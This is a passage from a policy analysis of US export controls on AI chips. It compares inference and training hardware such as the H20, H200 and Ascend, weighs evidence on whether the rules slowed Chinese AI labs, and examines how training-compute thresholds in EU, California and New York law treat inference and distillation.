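| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 4,000 | 3,350 | 4,800 | 1,600 |
| Link speed (GB per second) | 900 | 900 | 900 | 2,000 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 | 8,000 |
| Eight chips: time to read a 10,000-token prompt | 1.5 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
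| Eight chips: most tokens written per second | 8,800 | 7,200 | 10,900 | 3,600 |

The last two rows are for the 70-billion-parameter model. They assume that chips reach 40% of their peak speed when reading, and that 10,000-token conversations fill the memory when writing. They leave out delays from links and software.

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but by this estimate it generates about 20% more tokens. Its real lead is probably smaller, because it would have to run at more than half of its peak arithmetic speed, while the H100 would need only about 6%. The H20 is far worse for training. At 30% utilisation, completing the first worked example's training run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days would take about 2,700 H100s or about 18,000 H20s.

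The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it is good at both jobs. The Ascend 950PR has about half the H100's arithmetic speed and less than half its memory bandwidth. Huawei designed it for reading prompts and recommendation systems. Huawei also announced a sister chip for writing answers and training, the 950DT, which has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB per second and is due at the end of 2026.

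### Moving chips between training and serving

A developer can switch H100s or H200s from serving to training by loading different software, if a fast network connects the servers. Data centres built only for serving may not have such a network. H20s can also train models, but few developers would choose them to pre-train a large model because it would take so many chips.

Reinforcement learning makes better use of H20s, because a developer can generate rollouts on them and update the model on faster chips, sending only the new parameters to the H20s after each update. In the earlier worked example, generating rollouts took about 62% of the H100 time. If H20s took over that work, the developer could use more than half of its H100 time for other training, so H20s can help it build a better model even though they are poor at training.

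Some specialised inference chips are much harder to use for training. The first chip from Groq, an American company, has only 230 megabytes of memory, all of it on the processor and extremely fast. Holding the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 300 of these chips. Training typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must also store the adjustments to the parameters and running averages of those adjustments. Training the model would therefore take about 4,900 Groq chips, even before storing the intermediate results of each step. Such chips can still free capacity for research by handling customers' requests that would otherwise occupy chips that can train.

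### Limits on arithmetic and links, 2022 and 2023

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the US export rules. It introduced its first controls on AI chips in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exporting a chip to China required a licence only if the chip exceeded both 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and a transfer rate to other chips of 600 GB per second, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). BIS would normally refuse the licence.

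Nvidia responded by cutting the link speed of its A100 and H100 to 400 GB per second and selling the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. The new chips kept the originals' full arithmetic speed, so they were nearly as good for running models on a single server. They were also good enough for large training runs, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that BIS believed such chips could offer "nearly comparable" training capability.

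In October 2023, BIS removed the limit on link speed, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slow its links were. It also added limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. According to Export Compliance Daily, the lower tier of the new controls covered:

- chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6
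- chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2.

BIS said it wanted to control chips that were "still useful for training advanced AI". The H20 fell just below both limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Because the rule no longer limited link speed and did not limit memory, Nvidia could give the H20 full-speed links and faster memory than the H100. The rule therefore restricted training much more than inference.

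In December 2024, BIS also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. This made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own chips for inference.

### The H20 and H200, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected the requirement to cost it up to $5.5 billion, mostly for chips it had already made or committed to buy.

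That July, Nvidia announced that US officials had assured it they would now grant licences for H20 sales in China. In August, it agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. The licence requirement remained, so sales still depended on the government's approval.

Late in 2025, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the resulting rule, which took effect on January 15, 2026. BIS would consider applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. Exporters had to certify that the United States had enough supply, have the chips tested there by a third party and put safeguards on remote access.

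According to the Compute Law Blog, this policy covers chips with a TPP (a measure of arithmetic speed) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is within both limits, even though it has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic speed. Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 exceeds both.

Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States. But the Chinese government restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, with a third of the computing power of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping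 them without saying why.

### Overseas data centres and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting them in other countries or buying them through subsidiaries there. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips around the world (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

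This raised doubts about whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia still needed licences (Quartz, 2026). On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that they did, under an older requirement (BIS, 2026). But this requirement applied to buying chips, so a Chinese company could still rent time on chips someone else owned.

A BIS rule on renting chips took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommendation systems are exempt. BIS will consider applications case by case, and data centres that already provide this much computing power have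 90 days to get a licence. The text refers to the "training or running" of advanced models, so the rule's stated purpose includes inference.

Morrison Foerster reports that "significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or H200s. At 30% utilisation, these chips would take about 11 months to complete the training run in the first worked example. But they could complete the round of reinforcement learning in the other worked example, including 16 billion tokens of rollouts, in about 11 hours. A data centre just below the threshold is therefore of little use for pre-training a large model, but it can still do useful inference.

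The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. A developer could in principle rent capacity just below the threshold at several unlinked sites. That would work reasonably well for serving customers or generating rollouts, which are easy to divide, but not for one large training run. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds sites together.

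The threshold also measures only arithmetic. The rule covers chips that BIS already classifies as advanced, so it apparently leaves out the H20, which falls just below the 2023 limits.

### The defence bill

Congress may soon write stricter controls into law. On December 9, 2026, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three bills on chips, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what each would do:

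- **AI Overwatch Act:** bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts remote access to advanced chips and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- **Chip Security Act:** has the Commerce Department write rules to make exported AI chips traceable, either by tracking where they are or by monitoring inventories.
- **MATCH Act:** restricts sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and gives US partners 150 days to bring in similar controls.

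The bills would let Congress block individual licences for H200 sales, but would not ban the sales outright. The MATCH Act would also affect inference, by restricting the machines China needs to make substitutes for American chips.

### Should the United States sell chips that are good for inference?

Supporters of controls argue that selling such chips helps China build better models as well as run existing ones. RAND and Somala made this case about the H20, citing synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The hardware figures support part of this argument, since an H20 can probably generate rollouts about as fast as an H100. But the number of extra rollouts Chinese developers could use also depends on whether they have enough tasks and reliable checkers, which these figures don't measure.

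Supporters also object to what China could do with the models it already has. BIS argues that companies could use this computing power to run models that help with cyber-espionage or weapons development. This argument doesn't depend on whether inference improves future models. Reuters says several Chinese internet companies each obtained roughly 10,000 H200s. By the estimates in the table, that many chips could run up to 400,000 agents at once on a 70-billion-parameter model. A frontier model would be larger and its agents would handle much longer texts, so the same chips would run far fewer of them.

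Nvidia, by contrast, has argued for selling chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". When the US government allowed H20 sales in July 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch, so sales today could keep them dependent on Nvidia.

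Other critics worry that controls encourage China to develop its own chips. Experts interviewed for AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said the restrictions limit access to chips in the short term but give Beijing another reason to speed up its own production.

Nvidia has a financial interest in this debate, since China provided about 13% of its revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Faisal reports that Senator Jim Banks, who leads the AI Overwatch Act, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against a similar bill in 2025. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had increased Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Some supporters of controls have commercial interests too. Anthropic,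 for example, has called for strict controls and competes with the Chinese developers they would restrict.

The argument about lost revenue is weaker when chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell much of the same production to other customers. The argument about dependence is also weaker now, because Beijing held back H200s that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. That suggests China wants to replace American chips even when it can buy them, although years of US controls may be one reason.

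The argument about Chinese chipmakers is harder to dismiss, because a protected market gives Huawei customers and money to improve its chips. But the Ascend 950PR's main weakness in generating answers is its slow memory, and the H20 and H200 would fill that gap. Restricting those chips therefore has the most effect on inference while China lacks its own fast memory, and will have less if Huawei can make the 950DT in large numbers.

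## Have restrictions on deployment hardware slowed AI development?

Export rules on chips for running models can slow AI development only through a chain of causes, and each link needs its own evidence.

1. The rules leave developers with fewer usable chips than they would otherwise have had. Delivery figures and rental prices would show this, if they covered smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.
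2. Developers with fewer chips run their models less. Rationed services would show that customers lost out, and a fall in the number of rollouts would show that research did.
3. Running models less costs developers training data, revenue or experiments. Company accounts and training records would show this.
4. Their models improve more slowly than they would have done. Late releases and low test scores count as evidence only if nothing else, such as a failed idea, explains them better.

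A chip shortage doesn't always slow AI development, because a developer can limit its free users and keep all its research going. Companies publish almost nothing about how shortages affect their research, so the evidence has to come mostly from their chip supplies, the service they provide and the models they release.

### The H20 interruption of 2025

The closest thing to an experiment began on April 14, 2025, with the licence requirement for selling the H20 to China. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) reported that this effectively barred sales. A NewsX timeline says sales resumed in July, though deliveries had not yet restarted. So for at least three months, China lost new supplies of a chip suited to inference, while the rules on training chips stayed the same.

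#### Stockpiles and other sources of chips

Chinese companies had expected the ban. *Nvidia Faces Dilemma* (Liu) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. According to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, those three companies asked for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, with delivery by the end of May if possible. Nvidia delivered fewer because of the ban, but still shipped several billion dollars' worth.

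The H20s that the three companies received early may have been enough to cover the interruption between April and July. The rush orders were worth more than $12 billion, or about $12,000 a chip, so $3 billion would have bought some 250,000 chips. That is three months' supply at a million a year.

The ban also didn't stop Chinese companies from getting chips in other ways, such as renting Nvidia chips abroad. Techzine, a technology news site, reports a belief that DeepSeek's investor High-Flyer secretly supplied the company with some restricted Nvidia chips, and that others came through shell companies with access to public cloud services. Nvidia's sales figures for China don't include chips obtained in these ways, so a fall in sales overstates the fall in usable chips.

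#### DeepSeek's missing model

The best evidence that these restrictions have slowed AI development comes from DeepSeek. The company had planned to release R2, the successor to its R1 reasoning model, in May 2025, according to techpartner.news' *DeepSeek R2 launch stalled as CEO baulks at progress* (2025). On June 26, The Information reported that US export controls had stalled the company's progress.

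TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025) repeats a claim that DeepSeek trained R1 on 50,000 Nvidia chips, 30,000 of them H20s. The 50,000 figure more likely counts all the chips DeepSeek had access to, because training V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on, took 2.788 million chip-hours, which 50,000 chips would have completed in 56 hours. If H20s made up 60% of DeepSeek's chips, the company relied heavily on them.

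Techzine explains how a shortage of chips for inference could have held up training. Chinese companies and government agencies had widely adopted R1, and most ran it on H20s in the cloud, which reportedly left DeepSeek with no capacity to train its next model. In this account, serving users held research back, the opposite of the feedback loop that RAND described. DeepSeek probably gained little from this use of R1, because it had published the model for anyone to run and the customers were paying cloud companies.

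The shortage also affected serving users. TechNode reported problems with deploying R1, and Reuters' *DeepSeek's R2 AI Model Could Create Too Much Demand for Nvidia Chips* (2025) warned that a lack of H20s could hamper the adoption of R2 after its release.

The delay has at least two other possible explanations. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with R2's performance, and either too few chips or a method that didn't work could have caused that. SiliconANGLE (2025) also cites three anonymous sources who said that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to develop R2 on Huawei's chips after the H20 ban. If the switch caused the delay, the ban was an indirect cause, but the problem was training on unfamiliar hardware rather than a lack of compute for inference.

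DeepSeek kept improving its models during the ban. In late May, six weeks after the ban began, it released an R1 update that brought the model back in line with top models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed*.

#### Test scores before, during and after

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The table gives Epoch AI's published scores for leading Chinese models released in 2025.

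| Period | Model and release date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | DeepSeek-R1, January 20 | 139.3 |
| During | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, April 29 | 139.4 |
| During | DeepSeek-R1 update, May 28 | 141.8 |
| After | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 25 | 145.3 |
| After | Qwen3-Max, September 24 | 145.3 |
| After | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, November 6 | 145.1 |
| After | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 1 | 144.6 |

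The best Chinese score rose six points between January and late July, and nearly all of the rise came after the ban began. The score then stayed flat for four months.

Whether the ban looks harmless depends on how long a loss of chips takes to result in weaker model releases. If the effect is immediate, the ban looks harmless. But chips take perhaps three to six months to go into service, so the H20s that Nvidia would have shipped between April and July 2025 would have come into use between July 2025 and January 2026. Developers would then have needed time to generate data, train on it and test the result. With these delays, a shortage would produce roughly the flat progress seen in autumn.

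American models are a natural comparison group because the ban didn't affect their developers, but the result depends on the starting date. Between April 14 and December 1, the leading US score rose by 10 points and the leading Chinese score by 6. If the comparison starts on April 16, the day OpenAI released o3, the US gain falls to 7.2 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year. At that rate, China fell a further 3.4 months behind by the first comparison and 1.1 months by the second.

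The scores are also imprecise. The interval for Qwen3-235B Thinking runs from 141.9 to 148.4, which is wider than the whole rise since January. The flat period could be chance, or US developers could have done well in the autumn for reasons unrelated to chips. The interruption was too short, and companies had prepared for it too well, for these scores to establish whether the restrictions slowed AI development.

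### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

A Reuters report of November 26, 2026, is the most direct evidence that restrictions are affecting release dates. The Business Times published it in full as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but had not. One person familiar with the matter said the delay was partly because American companies' safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Z.ai still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year. The same person said the new US limits on renting chips could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

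Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. On that schedule, its next flagship, Kimi K4, would arrive in mid-2027, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

Reuters' sources are unnamed, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete loss of access, which has not happened. The rental rule is unlikely to explain why GLM-5.5 had already missed its date, because the rule had been in force for only a week and existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence. Reuters' source attributed the delay to distillation becoming harder, which is unrelated to hardware.

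The report also can't show the effect of losing inference capacity alone. The rule covers chips that are good at both training and inference, so Moonshot would lose capacity for both together. KIberblick cites The Information's reporting that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3, but they could have been decisive for pre-training, rollouts or both.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers losing access to chips and to American models at the same time. This overlap makes it even harder to tell which loss matters more. Moonshot has reportedly found a partial way around the loss of model access. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, it began distilling Google and Meta models, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

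There are early signs that the rental rule is reducing Chinese demand. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres were approaching US customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300, a newer chip than the H200, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though rental prices can fall for many other reasons.

If Moonshot's forecast came true and the time between its major models doubled, its average lag behind the frontier would less than double. Suppose each major model is four months behind the best US model on release. With six months between releases, the gap grows to ten months before the next release and averages seven. With a year between releases, it grows to 16 months and averages ten. The longer interval adds three months to the average lag, or less if Moonshot releases good updates in between. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example,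 came out in October, three months after K3.

### Rationed services, prices and money

DeepSeek has told users that it is short of compute. From November 15, 2026, its app stopped supporting long conversations that had been inactive for 72 hours and read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file. In the app's notices, DeepSeek gave "insufficient compute" as the reason, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026).

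Both limits apply to long texts, which use the most memory and attention compute, so they are a sensible way to save inference capacity. The notices contained no explanation for DeepSeek's capacity shortage. The limits began four days before the rental rule took effect, so DeepSeek may have been preparing for the rule. But it may just as well have had more users than it could serve, or have moved chips to training.

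Many users complained, and some said they would pay for a subscription if DeepSeek offered one. A developer that charges nothing for its app loses little money by rationing it. The limits show that a shortage affected users, but a company protecting its research would probably have imposed them too.

Alibaba provides some first-hand evidence that serving customers can take resources away from research. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who was then leading the Qwen team, said that meeting delivery demands took up most of the team's resources. But he was comparing Alibaba with OpenAI, and did not measure how much research a particular export rule had prevented. The accounts of shortages at Moonshot and Z.ai come from unnamed people.

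Prices are weaker evidence. Leading Chinese developers reportedly raised theirs in August 2026, possibly to ration scarce chips. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) instead attributes the increases to developers seeking better returns on growing investments after a long price war.

China's developers are also short of money. ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) summarises a study of 13 listed Chinese companies by the research firm Rhodium Group. Rhodium expects the companies' spending on AI infrastructure to rise by 103% in 2026, to $139 billion, and expects revenue from their AI labs to cover less than 8% of that. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all have negative cash flows. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the study, told The New York Times that limits on financing "will be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run.

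Chip controls are therefore unlikely to slow the large Chinese companies by reducing their revenue. If a shortage of serving chips halved their labs' revenue, the loss would equal less than 4% of the companies' planned infrastructure spending. Lost revenue would hurt independent developers such as Moonshot more, because they have no profitable parent and investors may judge them by how fast their revenue grows.

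### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI measures how many months the best Chinese models are behind the best US models. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last date on which the leading US model scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. On December 1, 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was 145.3, which was 1.5 points below the score of o3. That model had come out in April, so the gap was about seven and a half months. Since 2023, the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

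The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a statistical method from school testing, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Under the formula, a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty matches its ability. CAISI weights five fields equally (cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so individual tasks don't all count the same.

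CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5. On CAISI's scale, where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

The gap varied widely by subject. V4 matched GPT-5.5 on one of the three mathematics tests and was three points behind on the other two. It scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of converting software from one programming language to another, and 32% to 71% on difficult hacking problems.

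CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export rules, so it has an interest in the results. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were unpublished, which makes it harder for a developer to train for the test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about level with models that were two months old, but DeepSeek conceded in its technical paper that the gap was three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes.

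| Measured by | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, spring 2026 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 and the frontier, spring 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best downloadable and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |

The last row, from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), compares downloadable models with closed ones. This is an indirect comparison of countries, since nearly all leading Chinese models are downloadable and the leading US models are closed. Edwards and Emberson had found an average gap of three months in October 2025. They also put the gap at 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year. The four-month and 8-point figures can both be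 right if closed models have recently made large jumps, because a downloadable model can then be many points behind a closed model that is only a few weeks old.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July 2026. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Lambert estimated that it had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Hacking was an exception at first, with K3 scoring 32.2% in joint British and American tests against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

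Three months later, Moonshot had closed much of that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the October model matched a Claude model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. In July, the British institute had estimated that downloadable models were four to seven months behind at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its latest results suggest that this lag has broadly held.

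None of these estimates measures the effect of export controls. Epoch AI's data start in January 2023, three months after the first controls, so they include no period without controls. A steady gap of seven months means that Chinese models improve about as fast as American models did seven months earlier. Without controls, Chinese models might have matched American ones, or they might still have been seven months behind because their developers lacked money or experience.

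### Strong models built under controls

One objection is that China has built excellent models despite years of restrictions. When Kimi K3 was released, it trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in rankings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*. It quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whose report on K3 is titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

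The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a performance gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, although American private investment in AI was 23 times as large as China's. The investment figure exaggerates the difference in resources, because a large part of China's spending comes from listed companies' own budgets. Rhodium puts China's build-out of AI infrastructure at 15 to 20% of the American level, so the American build-out is still five to seven times as large.

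However, these models don't show that China can do without restricted chips. Moonshot reportedly relied on Nvidia chips abroad for K3. DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* reports a claim by an unnamed senior US official that DeepSeek trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite the controls. Reuters could not learn how the official knew. If both accounts are right, the two strongest examples of success under the controls are evidence that the controls had gaps. Closing those gaps could then have a larger effect than the earlier rules did.

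#### Doing more with each chip

Efficiency gains are better evidence that developers can adapt. CAISI compared V4's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive US model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. These costs are based on developers' prices, which may not reflect how much compute each model needs.

In place of its late flagship, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on November 23. The company adapted an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and it credits design changes with making GLM-5.4 as good as models three or four times the size, with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, better design can make up for some missing hardware. But American developers can look for the same savings and apply them to far more chips, so efficiency helps a Chinese developer stay competitive more than catch up.

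#### Serving on Huawei chips

A developer can also serve customers on Chinese chips and keep its Nvidia chips for research. By the estimates in the previous section, Huawei's Ascend 950PR processes prompts and generates answers about half as fast as an H100. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s and uses 4,000 of them for serving. With 8,000 Ascend chips, it could serve all its customers on Huawei hardware and increase the number of H100s available for research from 6,000 to 10,000, or by two-thirds.

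DeepSeek seems to have prepared for restrictions on deployment hardware. Before releasing V4, it gave Huawei, but not American chipmakers, several weeks of early access to tune Huawei's software to run the model. Serving is easier to move to Huawei's chips than training, and trying to train R2 on those chips may have delayed it.

Where Huawei chips can replace banned inference chips, the ban does little to slow research. This depends on Huawei making enough chips and on software that runs well on them. In 2025, The Decoder reported that DeepSeek's models were heavily tuned for Nvidia hardware and that cloud providers found the Chinese alternatives less powerful. DeepSeek's limits on its own app in November 2026 suggest that it still didn't have enough chips of any kind.

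### Effects on service, release dates and capability

The table grades two things separately: whether an effect occurred, and whether a shortage of chips for running models caused it.

| Effect | Main evidence | Did it occur? | Did a shortage of chips for inference cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse service | DeepSeek's notices to users in 2026; reports that R1 was short of H20s in 2025 | Strong evidence | Moderate. DeepSeek blamed a lack of compute, but did not connect it with export rules. |
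| Later releases | R2 missed its planned date in 2025, and GLM-5.5 in 2026; Moonshot forecasts longer intervals | Moderate evidence for R2 and GLM-5.5; only a forecast for Moonshot | Weak. Other reported causes include poor results, a switch to Huawei chips and harder distillation. |
| Weaker models | Chinese scores stayed flat from July to December 2025 | Weak evidence, given the wide margins of error and the strong models of 2026 | Very weak. No published comparison separates lost inference from lost training capacity, money or access to American models. |

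## What does this mean for rules and pauses based on training compute?

Thresholds based on training compute still cover most of the strongest models, but they can miss a model whose ability comes from a teacher model or from long reasoning after release. A pause on pre-training alone has a similar gap, because the developer can continue most of its research.

### Ord's argument

In an October 2025 report, Ord asked what happens to AI governance if developers put most of their extra compute into running models. The answer depends on whether they run the models during deployment or during training. Extra inference at deployment makes every task more expensive, while a developer pays only once for extra inference during training and ends up with a stronger model.

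If a model needs 100 times as much inference at deployment to reach a given level of ability, the developer's chips can run only a hundredth as many copies when it is ready. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace, so governments and safety researchers could study them before companies used them widely. Downloadable models would matter somewhat less, and stealing a model would be less profitable, because whoever ran it would still have to pay for the inference. But someone who wanted only a few answers, such as help with a biological weapon, could still afford them, and more models would be good enough to provide them.

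Developers can also spread inference over many sites, so they would need fewer giant data centres. Governments that monitor the largest ones would then see less of frontier AI development. Ord expects export controls and checks on cloud customers to become less effective too, because more companies could supply the compute.

If a developer instead uses inference during training, the improved model doesn't have to reason for as long, so copies of it stay cheap to run. If the developer publishes the model, everyone who downloads it gets the improvement. Ord worries most that repeated rounds of amplification and distillation could quickly make a company's internal models much stronger without outsiders knowing, so governments could not tell whether they needed emergency measures. He therefore wants companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

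#### What happens to thresholds

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. He equates each tenfold increase in inference with 3 to 10 times the pre-training. Over the four tenfold increases in his example, that gives a wide range, and the model would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Many models also stop improving long before they use that much inference.

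Ord had made a stronger claim in February 2025, when he wrote that inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training compute thresholds. By October he thought it would "potentially undermine" the thresholds, and he said regulators need not abandon them. He also added "somewhat" to his prediction that it would reduce the importance of downloadable models.

*The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, argues that the way companies deploy models has made governance centred on training obsolete, a position closer to Ord's earlier one. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This shows that a strong model can fall below the threshold, but it is weaker evidence that inference was the reason, because DeepSeek's training methods were also unusually efficient.

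Ruiloba Portilla finds that longer thinking only partly makes up for less training compute, which supports Ord's milder view. So the strongest model at any time will probably still be above the training compute threshold. But a weaker model can also be dangerous, and a smaller model that reasons for longer may match the abilities of last year's frontier models.

### What the laws count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's recitals count synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward this total, as well as pre-training, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do the same. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the modified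 model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law doesn't mention synthetic data or specify whether the compute for reinforcement learning includes generating the rollouts.

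That second omission could decide whether the law covers a model. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, with the method that takes 10N FLOP per token. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, just above the threshold. But 4N of those 10N FLOP are used to run models without changing them, and leaving them out lowers the total to 9.4 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold.

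The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million of compute to train. It also covered any model distilled from one of those, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, which has no clause on distillation.

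#### One student model under three laws

Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter student on 12 trillion tokens. This takes about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, at 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, costs about $9 million. A teacher with 300 billion active parameters generated 10 trillion of those tokens, which took another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the teacher took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million.

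| Law | What it counts | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training and data generation: 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁵, so presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Training: 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Far below 10²⁶, even with data generation added |
| RAISE Act, with the June 2025 distillation clause | The teacher's status and the student's cost | Covered, because the student costs more than $5 million |
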